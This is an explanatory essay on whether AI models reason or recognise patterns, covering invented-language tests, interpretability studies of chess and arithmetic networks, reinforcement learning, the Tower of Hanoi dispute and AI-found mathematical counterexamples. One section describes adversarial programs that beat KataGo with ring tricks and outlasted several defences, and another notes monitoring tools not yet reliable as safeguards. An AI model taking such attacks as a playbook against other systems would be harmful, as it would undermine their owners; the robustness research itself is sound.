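The strongest evidence that language models can go beyond familiar text comes from invented languages. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of such languages to several models in plain English, without examples. They designed the rules so that correct answers would look very different from ordinary text.

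In one experiment, the researchers tested whether the models were just repeating odd material from the prompt. They listed letter pairs that are rare in English and asked for either an ordinary English story or a story in a language made of those pairs. The listed pairs made up 0.2 percent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story and 57 percent in its typical story in the new language. Both prompts contained the same list, so GPT-4o must have used the instruction as well.

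The hardest task was a translation with about 17 rules, in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The researchers scored each answer by its similarity to the correct one, from 0 to 1. Qwen, an open-weight model, had a median score of 0.65 when it could reason first, and occasionally got the translation exactly right. GPT-4o had the next-best median, at 0.06, and Qwen without reasoning scored lower.

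The exact translations refute the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns of text, since even a few would be enough to do so. But the results don't show that models follow new rules reliably. On most of the tasks, Zimmerman and colleagues counted any clear movement in the right direction as success, and four of their five set-ups nearly always failed at the hardest task. Models also did worse on the harder translation task than on the easier one, which fits the chess results, in which models did worse as positions became stranger.

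### What happened in Go

All the tests so far used cases that researchers chose in advance. An opponent can instead search for the cases a program handles worst. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The new program played KataGo repeatedly and learned from the results.

The attacking program won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it lost to amateurs. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly rated as safe until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick and beat several top programs without a computer's help. These programs had learned mostly from games against copies of themselves, which may seldom have produced such rings.

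Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. But a retrained attacker won 65 percent of its games against the version from December 2023. Another won 56 percent against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
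- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A newly trained one still won 81 percent of its games, using less than 5 percent of the computing power that had gone into training the defender. When KataGo searched eight times as much, that attacker won only 4 percent, but an attacker from the last round won 42 percent even against a very deep search.
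- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a Go program on the type of network used in language models. It lost 78 percent of its games to a retrained attacker.

The defences made attacks take more resources but did not stop them. Most of the new attacks used rings again, in variations that people handle easily. KataGo had learned to defend against particular versions of the trick, but not to recognise a ring in general. Tseng and colleagues found that blocking a known attack takes few resources, so training on a much larger variety of attacks might still work.

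A forecaster can't conclude that a model is safe from an opponent who can keep trying just because it has a high average score or has withstood known attacks. The model's owner should pay someone to look for failures and record how much effort each one took to find.

### How these tests mislead

**Leaked test items.** If a supposedly unfamiliar case was in the training data, the model's score will be too high. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from their tests and found only one, in unrelated text. Such a search can't cover a commercial model's secret training data. Fascendini and colleagues asked models to complete test items word for word. This method works for commercial models too, though a model may have seen an item without being able to recite it. Publishing a test also spoils it for later use. All 30 altered riddles are now online with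 their answers, so a forecaster needs to write new ones.

Tests at low reasoning settings can understate what a model can do. None of the models in the riddle study used an extended reasoning mode, and most of the language models in the chess study ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Limits on answer length can have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to give a legal move in 72 percent of the strangest chess positions, but in 40 percent of those positions its answer reached the length limit, nearly always before it had given a move. Among the answers that fit within the limit, 54 percent were illegal. To predict what a model could do for a determined user, a forecaster should test it at the highest reasoning setting that user could afford.

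Unfamiliar cases can also be harder. The player to move was in check in 54 percent of the strangest chess positions, compared with 0.4 percent of the familiar ones. A player in check has few legal moves, so a model that overlooks the check will usually break the rules. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22 percent of the strangest positions with a check and 0.9 percent of those without one.

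Measuring move quality has the same problem. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with search, lost 3.9 hundredths of a pawn per move on familiar positions and 53.7 on the strangest, nearly 14 times as much. It still played far better than the language models, but its loss grew by a larger multiple than theirs did on average. Some of that increase may be because its network had never seen such boards either. Mirrored boards like those in Gobet and Simon's memory test would avoid most of this problem, because they are stranger but no harder.

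None of the language models in these studies is current. Zimmerman and colleagues, for example, published in September 2026 but used GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. A trend across old models can mislead as much as a single old score. With little or no reasoning, the average loss on the strangest chess positions fell from about 987 for GPT-3.5 to 898 for GPT-4o and 846 for GPT-5. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected another small drop, but raising GPT-5's reasoning effort cut the loss to 299.

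## Looking inside a model for patterns or procedures

Tests on unfamiliar cases can suggest whether a model relies on stored patterns or on a procedure, but they cover only the kinds of cases someone thought to include. Researchers who have the model's weights can also study how it arrives at its answers.

### Reading activity and changing it

For every input, a neural network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, with each layer working on the results of the layer before. Researchers usually study them in three steps:

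1. They guess at a quantity the network might compute on the way to its answer, such as the carried digit in a sum, and try to read it from the activations. Often they train a "probe", a small separate model that predicts the quantity from the activations.
2. They change the activations that seem to hold the quantity, by setting them to zero or replacing them with activations from a different input.
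3. They check whether the answer changes as the guess predicts. If the network uses a carried 1, removing it should lower the next digit by one and leave the other digits alone.

Reading a quantity proves little without the other two steps, because a network can contain information that it never uses. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information. A probe may also compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on a network with random weights and seeing how well it does.

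### Arithmetic from many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used these methods in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to study how four language models, all now old, answered problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out their working. Their main example was the smaller of two versions of Meta's Llama 3, which processes any number up to 1,000 as a single unit rather than as separate digits.

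They replaced activations with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and noted which replacements changed the answer. The parts they found this way accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get the answers right. (A neuron here is a single unit with one activation.)

Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 percent of the important neurons to a simple pattern that activated them. One neuron was highly active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number.

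Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For 226 − 68, the rule for answers between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. If another rule favours even answers, 16 remain, and if another favours answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are left. A rule for an overlapping range could then single out 158. Each rule in the model only adds a little to the scores of the answers it favours, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

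The researchers tested this account by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and it usually fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply.

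Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". The heuristics are stored patterns, but a few of them can cover many cases. For example, 20 rules for which block of fifty an answer falls in and 50 rules for its remainder when divided by fifty could together identify any of 1,000 answers. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a model without a procedure will fail on most new cases. However, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with an answer of 4,000, so the model may start to fail abruptly outside the range it was trained on.

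In a sample of 100 problems, more rules applied on average to those the model got wrong than to those it got right, so counting the rules would not have predicted its mistakes. The difference was that the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong. In a model whose developers had saved copies during training, the rules built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign of an earlier, different method.

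The result may depend on how a model reads numbers. Column addition needs separate digits, and these models didn't receive numbers that way. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez in which networks trained on multi-digit addition handled the digit positions separately and in parallel, which is closer to column addition.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The neural network in Leela Chess Zero can pick a move in a single pass, without the engine's search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network relies only on recognition when it plays this way. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate.

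The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing lands on h4 until two half-moves later. To test this, the researchers slightly altered each board and copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered board to the original. They compared the effect of copying the square where the player's second move would land with the effect of copying other squares.

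Changing that square in one of the later layers had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. Changing the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved would have cut it only to about 37 percent. The researchers also found a connection that carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero was enough to cut a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights.

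This is strong evidence that the network can look ahead, but it doesn't show how often the network does so. The researchers had selected hard puzzles that the network solved, and many began with a sacrifice. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the same network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, along several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position on the board.

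So even if nobody gave a network a search program, a forecaster can't conclude that it only recognises patterns. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search is similar in design and strength to Leela's, and it may have learned to look ahead too.

### A right answer that the network doesn't give

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer produced the winning move but the complete network played a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' measurements on them. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, as a probe could read the player's next winning move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

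The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 percent the network played a quiet move instead. This suggested that the last layers favour safe moves. The researchers tested the idea by shifting the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 72 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it newly solved 519 but failed 129 that it had solved before.

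The last layer still makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the complete network was rated 2268 and the version without its last layer 1670. Caution probably helps in most positions but hurts in the rare ones where a sacrifice wins.

So a forecaster who learns that a model contains a procedure can't assume that the model will follow it. For dangerous capabilities, it is worse to make the opposite mistake and take a wrong answer as proof that the model can't find the right one. The full Leela engine solved the forgotten puzzles when it had enough time to search. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela, but the experiments that established the cause used only one network.

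### From memorising to a general method

Some networks change methods during training. The best-known example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a loop, the way hours add on a clock. After 112 the loop starts again at 0, so 55 + 71 makes 126 − 113, or 13. A network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Much later, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply, a change researchers call "grokking".

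*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the method the network had learned in terms of rotations. The number 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn, and 71 becomes 71/113. Together they make one full turn and 13/113 of another, which gives the answer 13. Neighbouring answers are only about 3 degrees apart on such a circle, so the network combines several circles on which the numbers come in different orders. In effect, it gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b the score

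Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where each k stands for one of the circles. The score is highest when c is the correct answer, whether or not the pair was in the training data.

The network's internals changed more gradually than its test scores. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's errors using only the rotations that matter for the general method, and again with those rotations removed. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts of the general method were already in place, but the memorised answers interfered with them until further training removed those answers.

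Such measures could give a forecaster early warning, but Nanda and colleagues could design them only because they already knew which method the network would learn. The measures would work better for a second model learning the same task than for the first model to learn a new task.

Some networks start by learning general patterns rather than memorising. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained small models on an invented grammar with broad word categories divided into narrower ones. The model they followed most closely began with patterns that were too general and then learned the exceptions. It had learned the broad categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

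### Variety in the training data

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026), Li and Webb investigated what makes a network learn a rule. They trained networks on short sequences of arbitrary symbols. With words instead of symbols, one sequence might be "cat dog cat, sun tree", which continues with "sun" because the pattern is ABA. The sequence "cat dog dog, sun tree" continues with "tree" because the pattern is ABB.

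To solve the task, a trained network used three components in an early layer to link the third word to whichever earlier word matched it. The components' output was very similar for any two examples of the same pattern, whatever the words were. Later layers used this information to select the right word to finish the sequence.

To test whether the network used a rule, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third word separately over 1,000 ABA sequences and 1,000 ABB sequences. They then added the difference between the averages to the activations for a new sequence, without changing any of its words. If the network stores the pattern separately from the words, it should give the answer the other pattern requires. The "flip rate" is the share of cases in which it did.

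| What varied in training | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | Near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Share of symbols that always played the same role, A or B | Near 0% (all of them) | 98% (none of them) |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% (50 symbols) | Close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 symbols | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |

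The comparison of two rules with ten is less clean than the others, because the ten rules also used longer patterns.

Networks with a low flip rate could still do well on ordinary tests. If "cat" only ever played the role of A in training, a network can infer ABA from "cat" in third place without comparing any words. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the roles, so symbols that had always been A became B. Networks trained on 100 symbols, each tied to one role, failed this test despite scoring almost perfectly on ordinary sequences. Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed it, even when every symbol had been tied to one role.

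The larger vocabulary probably helped because it made the shortcut harder to learn. With 10,000 symbols, a network has to learn 10,000 separate roles to use the shortcut, but it has to learn the rule only once.

A larger network can learn more shortcuts. With a vocabulary of 50, a network with 86 million parameters reached 95 percent accuracy while its flip rate was still zero. The flip rate rose sharply only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A network with half a million parameters took longer to reach the same accuracy, but by then its flip rate was already 96 percent. Li and Webb think it was too small to learn the shortcut.

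The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Even a simple network without attention, the mechanism that lets language models relate words to one another, reached a flip rate of 100 percent. Li and Webb found a similar but weaker effect on a second task, where the network had to remember which attribute belonged to which name. The flip rate on that task was 44 percent when every symbol had a fixed role in training.

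A low flip rate alone doesn't prove that a network lacks a rule, because the rule might be stored in a form that this change doesn't affect. The failures on reversed roles are better evidence that the small-vocabulary networks relied on a shortcut.

The study suggests that more varied training data can turn a skill based on stored patterns into one based on a procedure. If nearly all the worn bearings in the pump model's records came from one manufacturer's pumps, the model might be recognising the manufacturer rather than the wear. The engineer could test it on worn bearings in other manufacturers' pumps and on other faults in that manufacturer's pumps. Records from other manufacturers might then improve the model more than additional records from the same one.

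The change can also come late and suddenly, while the score on familiar cases hardly moves because it is already near its maximum. A forecaster who follows only that score would miss the change. A model that failed on unfamiliar cases last year should therefore be tested on them again after it is trained for longer or on different data, even if its score on familiar cases is the same.

### How much of a large model researchers can explain

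Results from small networks may not hold for large ones. Li and Webb's networks developed only one of the three kinds of component that earlier researchers had found in large language models solving similar problems. Large models also train on many tasks, so they may learn a procedure for one and keep using stored patterns for another. Nikankin and colleagues studied large models, but only on short arithmetic problems.

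Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models completely. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus to safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months, and said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) had reported a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

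The company Goodfire is more optimistic, arguing that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most people assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that researchers may need to explain fewer neurons for any one input, but explaining each neuron still wouldn't show how they work together.

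A partial explanation of how a model works can be enough for a forecast. If a model needs an intermediate result to answer a question, a researcher can look for that result in the model's middle layers and then change it. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved tool for reading such results, with findings presented as preliminary.

Outside forecasters can seldom run these experiments on the leading commercial models, because they don't have the weights. They have to rely on what developers publish or on researchers to whom developers give access. Internal evidence is most useful to them when it predicts a failure they can check without the weights, such as the wrong answers Li and Webb's networks gave when the roles were reversed.

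## Measuring what step-by-step reasoning adds

A forecaster who can't see inside a model can still measure how much it gains from step-by-step reasoning by running it on the same unfamiliar cases with and without it. The gain matters most where no stored pattern fits, because the model may still be able to build an answer from steps it has learned.

### Running the same cases twice

Suppose the engineer with the pump model collects 200 unfamiliar faults, first makes the model answer immediately, and then lets it write out its reasoning.

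| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right without reasoning | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong without reasoning | 72 | 48 |

The score rises from 40 to 70 percent. Of the 120 failures, 72 became successes, or 60 percent. This share is more useful than the gain in percentage points, which depends on how many failures there were to fix. A model that goes from 90 to 96 percent without getting any previously right answers wrong also fixes 60 percent of its failures but gains only 6 points.

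Some of the 72 corrections were probably luck. Language models usually vary their answers from run to run, so a second run without reasoning would also correct some of the failures. If it corrected 18 of them, or 15 percent, reasoning would account for about 45 of the 60 percentage points. The 12 answers that went from right to wrong with reasoning need the same check.

Reasoning also uses more tokens. GPT-5 used about 17,000 per position on the strangest chess boards, enough for hundreds of short answers. If the most common of 100 quick answers is right as often as one reasoned answer, the model needed more attempts rather than a different method.

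The same comparison works for look-ahead search and for tools, as long as the engineer adds them one at a time. A tool can add its own knowledge. A pump simulator, for example, contains physics that the model may lack, so a gain from using it is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. That gain still counts in a forecast if the model's users will have the simulator.

### How AlphaZero turns search into recognition

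AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how recognition and search can improve each other. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and learned each game by playing against itself. It works roughly like this:

1. A neural network takes in a position. It gives each legal move a probability and gives the position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).
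2. A search program tries out moves from the current position, over and over. It favours moves that have turned out well so far and moves to which the network gave a high probability.
3. Whenever the search reaches a new position, the network values it, and the search updates its estimate of every move that led there.
4. After 800 of these passes, the program plays a move, usually one that the search tried often.
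5. Training then adjusts the network. Its probabilities move closer to the search's choices, and its values move closer to the results of the games.

In step 2, the search picks the move with the highest score

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of passes so far, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so even an unlikely move eventually gets a turn.

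Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 0.6 and a sacrifice only 0.05, and the quiet move keeps an average value of 0.1. Suppose also that c is 1 and untried moves start at a value of 0, and ignore all other moves. The search then tries the quiet move 21 times before it tries the sacrifice. If the sacrifice leads to a position worth 0.9, the search spends most of its remaining passes there and the program plays it, whereas the network alone would have played the quiet move.

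Training then raises the probability the network assigns to the sacrifice in similar positions, so it may later suggest the move immediately. Chase and Simon thought practice does much the same for chess masters.

DeepMind directly compared play with and without search for AlphaGo Zero, a slightly earlier Go program that worked in nearly the same way. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when the network simply played its most probable move. These ratings come mostly from games between programs, so the gap of 2,130 points doesn't mean what it would between human players. But an earlier version of AlphaGo, which used search when it beat the European champion Fan Hui, was rated 3,144 on the same scale, so the newer network played almost as well without search.

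Even that comparison understates what search contributes. The network learned its stored patterns from millions of searched moves, and it keeps them when it plays without search. The comparison therefore measures only what search adds during play.

Good patterns also greatly reduce the amount of search needed. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

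Ratings from different sources can't replace a comparison of this kind. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) lists the Leela engine at 3444 and the search-free network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2895. The ratings come from different scales, so their difference doesn't measure the value of search.

### Written reasoning

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. To give the product of 482,913 and 715,268 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication within that limit. Writing out the partial products first lets it use them in later steps. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that prompting large models to write out their working, called a chain of thought, made them much better at problems with several steps.

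Dionisopoulos and colleagues describe step-by-step reasoning as a search that the model itself guides. It works if the intermediate steps make the right answer more likely, whether or not a person can follow them.

Developers then found that training models on problems whose answers a program can check made them reason better. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of imitating examples. In a common version, the model writes several answers to one problem, and a program gives each a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the steps in above-average answers more likely and the steps in below-average answers less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below.

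If all eight answers are wrong, each one's score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of getting at least one of eight answers right. This kind of training therefore depends on the model already succeeding occasionally.

### Does the training add abilities or bring them out?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, allowing each up to several hundred attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models solved a larger share of the problems at least once. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more reliable at finding answers they could already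 reach, and that it narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 2 percent, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 99.4 percent. An invented example with two problems shows how the order can reverse.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
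|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

One reply was that a right answer doesn't prove the model solved the problem. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics contest that researchers often use for such tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23 percent chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also right, and on that measure the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts.

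Another reply was that Yue and colleagues had studied models with too little training. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed every time. This is evidence of new ability, but it is weaker than it seems, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would still fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time.

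The two sides are compatible if short training mainly makes existing successes more reliable, while longer training lets the model build on easier problems to solve harder ones. Who will use the model matters more for a forecast. Someone who can easily check answers and try hundreds of times may already get the answer from the model without this training, while someone with one attempt and no way to check it gets most of the training's benefit. A forecaster should therefore report results for one attempt and for as many attempts as a determined user could make.

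### What a model should learn before it reasons

In April 2026, Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied how earlier training affects what reinforcement learning can do. They took a language model with 7 billion parameters that played chess badly and trained copies of it on different kinds of chess data. They then used reinforcement learning to train each copy on four tasks, including choosing the best of five moves and listing a piece's legal moves.

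The most useful training data had hardly any prose. One set gave only the best move for each position, and another gave the best line of four to six half-moves followed by a verdict on the outcome. After more training on a mixture built around these two sets, the model did better on several tests than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 17 times as many parameters. The researchers also turned a chess engine's search into plain English, including the bad moves it searched and rejected, but training on this text made the model worse. They suggest that the text contained few informative moves among many stock phrases.

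The result fits Gobet's account of human masters, whose stored patterns supply moves worth searching. A model that cannot come up with good moves gains little from learning to describe a search.

Copies trained on the two best data sets, single moves and whole lines, played about equally well after reinforcement learning. The copies trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that didn't match the move they chose, while the copies trained on whole lines wrote reasoning consistent with their moves. So a forecaster can't judge how much the reasoning helped by reading it, because the model may have picked its move by recognition and written something unrelated. Running the model again without the written reasoning is a better test.

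Several measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted how well a copy would do afterwards. This result fits the view that this training builds on what a model already has, although a better start might equally help a model learn something new. Developers could use similar measurements as an early warning.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves without changing the method.

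In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. On easy versions, models with and without written reasoning did about equally well. Reasoning helped on harder versions, but both kinds of model failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as support for his long-held view that neural networks break down outside their training data. Claude solved the seven-disc version a little less than 80 percent of the time and the eight-disc version almost never. The eighth disc doubles the number of moves, which should have lowered the success rate only to about 60 percent if every move carried the same small risk of a mistake. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, told Marcus that the models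 did no better when the prompt gave them the solution method to follow.

Critics replied that the test itself caused some of the failures. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, or about 6,400 moves at roughly ten tokens a move, which is enough to write out the full solution for 12 discs but not for 13. But eight discs take only 255 moves, so the limit can't explain the failures at that size unless the model had already used most of its tokens on reasoning. Some models also described the pattern instead of writing out every move, which counted as failure.

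Alex Lawsen, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found a plainer scoring error in another puzzle, in which pairs of people had to cross a river in a three-seat boat under rules about who could be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, but the researchers still counted the models as having failed. Lawsen also reported that models could solve a large Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program that printed the moves.

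Marcus conceded that many people would also make mistakes with eight discs, but argued that we invented computers to avoid such mistakes. That criticism is fair for a model that has to do everything in its own text, but it matters less for a forecast of what a model can do for a user, because nearly any user can let it run a program. A forecaster needs results from tests both with and without code. A model that succeeds only with code can write the procedure as a program but can't reliably carry it out by itself, and it may have the same trouble with long tasks that no short program can do.

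Meyerson and colleagues (2025) removed much of that trouble by splitting the task into single moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They called a small, cheap language model separately for each move, giving it only the general strategy, the current state of the pegs and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since those were more often wrong, and repeated each call until one answer was several votes ahead of any other.

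This kind of voting works very well when mistakes are independent. If each answer is right 99 percent of the time and the system waits for a lead of three votes, it chooses a wrong move about once in a million. Voting would not help if repeated calls all made the same mistake.

The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so their result shows that language models can follow a long procedure, not that they can find one. The same underlying model can fail at 255 moves in one set-up and complete a million in another, so a forecaster should test the model in the best set-up that users are likely to have.

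### Why it helps to hide the rest of the problem

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) proved that there can be a reason to split up a task besides keeping the text short. It compared an ordinary chain of thought, where the model sees everything written so far, with a recursive model, which opens a fresh context for each subtask, solves it there and passes only the answer back.

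The main example is a nested calculation that keeps only the last digit of each result. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1), the model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16 and keeps the 6, then adds 1 to get 7.

Suppose that in every training problem the final answer equals the innermost result. In add(square(double(2)), 8), for example, the innermost result is 4, and the last addition gives 14, which becomes 4. A model given the whole text can get every training problem right by learning to copy the innermost result. But if the last number is 1 instead of 8, a model that does this will answer 4 when the right answer is 7. The recursive model can't learn this shortcut because it is given only 6 and 8 for the last addition.

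On familiar kinds of problems, Yang and colleagues found that isolation hardly matters. Their proof concerns an idealised learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits its training examples. If the true rule takes L bits to write down and the learner sees n random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new examples of the same kind is at most

(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

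With a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ set to 5 percent, the limit is about 0.7 percent. Letting the learner choose from a million times as many rules adds only about 20 bits, which raises the limit by about 0.014 percentage points. A model given the whole text needs a somewhat longer description of the true rule, but only by a constant factor, so it catches up given enough examples.

The formula doesn't cover unfamiliar problems, where the preference for short rules does harm. If copying is a shorter rule than calculating, the learner copies. Yang and colleagues proved that the learner can do perfectly on complete problems of the familiar kind and still fail when given one of the subtasks alone. In their experiments, ordinary chain of thought failed on problems only slightly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones.

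The same tendency to learn short rules would explain why Li and Webb's networks learned the general rule when the vocabulary was larger. Varied data and isolated subtasks both keep networks from learning a shortcut, either by making the shortcut longer or by hiding it.

Isolation works only if each subtask contains everything needed to solve it. For example, whether a valve reading is normal may depend on the pump's age. If the age appears only in the main task, the isolated model can't tell whether the reading is normal. The model can still learn shortcuts within a subtask, too. A forecaster can apply Yang and colleagues' idea without the mathematics by testing the model on some subtasks separately. A model that solves whole problems but not their parts has probably learned a shortcut.

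### Conjectures that AI disproved in 2026

Research mathematics is a harder test of reasoning than games and puzzles, which have known solutions, because nobody knows the answer beforehand and an answer is worth little without a proof.

Some early results came from systems that, like AlphaZero, combine a network that makes proposals with a program that checks them. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes small programs, an automatic scorer rates their output, and the model revises the best ones. A group of mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the group, thought an expert could perhaps have matched any one of these results in a few months.

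Larger results followed in 2026, and three of them disproved a well-known conjecture. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture from 1946, which says that the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The model had to supply a general proof, because the conjecture is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit, and a single arrangement of points could not disprove it. Nine outside mathematicians then verified the proof.

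By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a result that is much easier to check. The conjecture says that if formulas for turning one set of numbers into another pass a certain test, they can be reversed. A counterexample is a set of formulas that passes the test but sends two different inputs to the same output, which anyone with algebra software can confirm quickly. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it, so easy checking can't have been enough, and something must have narrowed down where to look.

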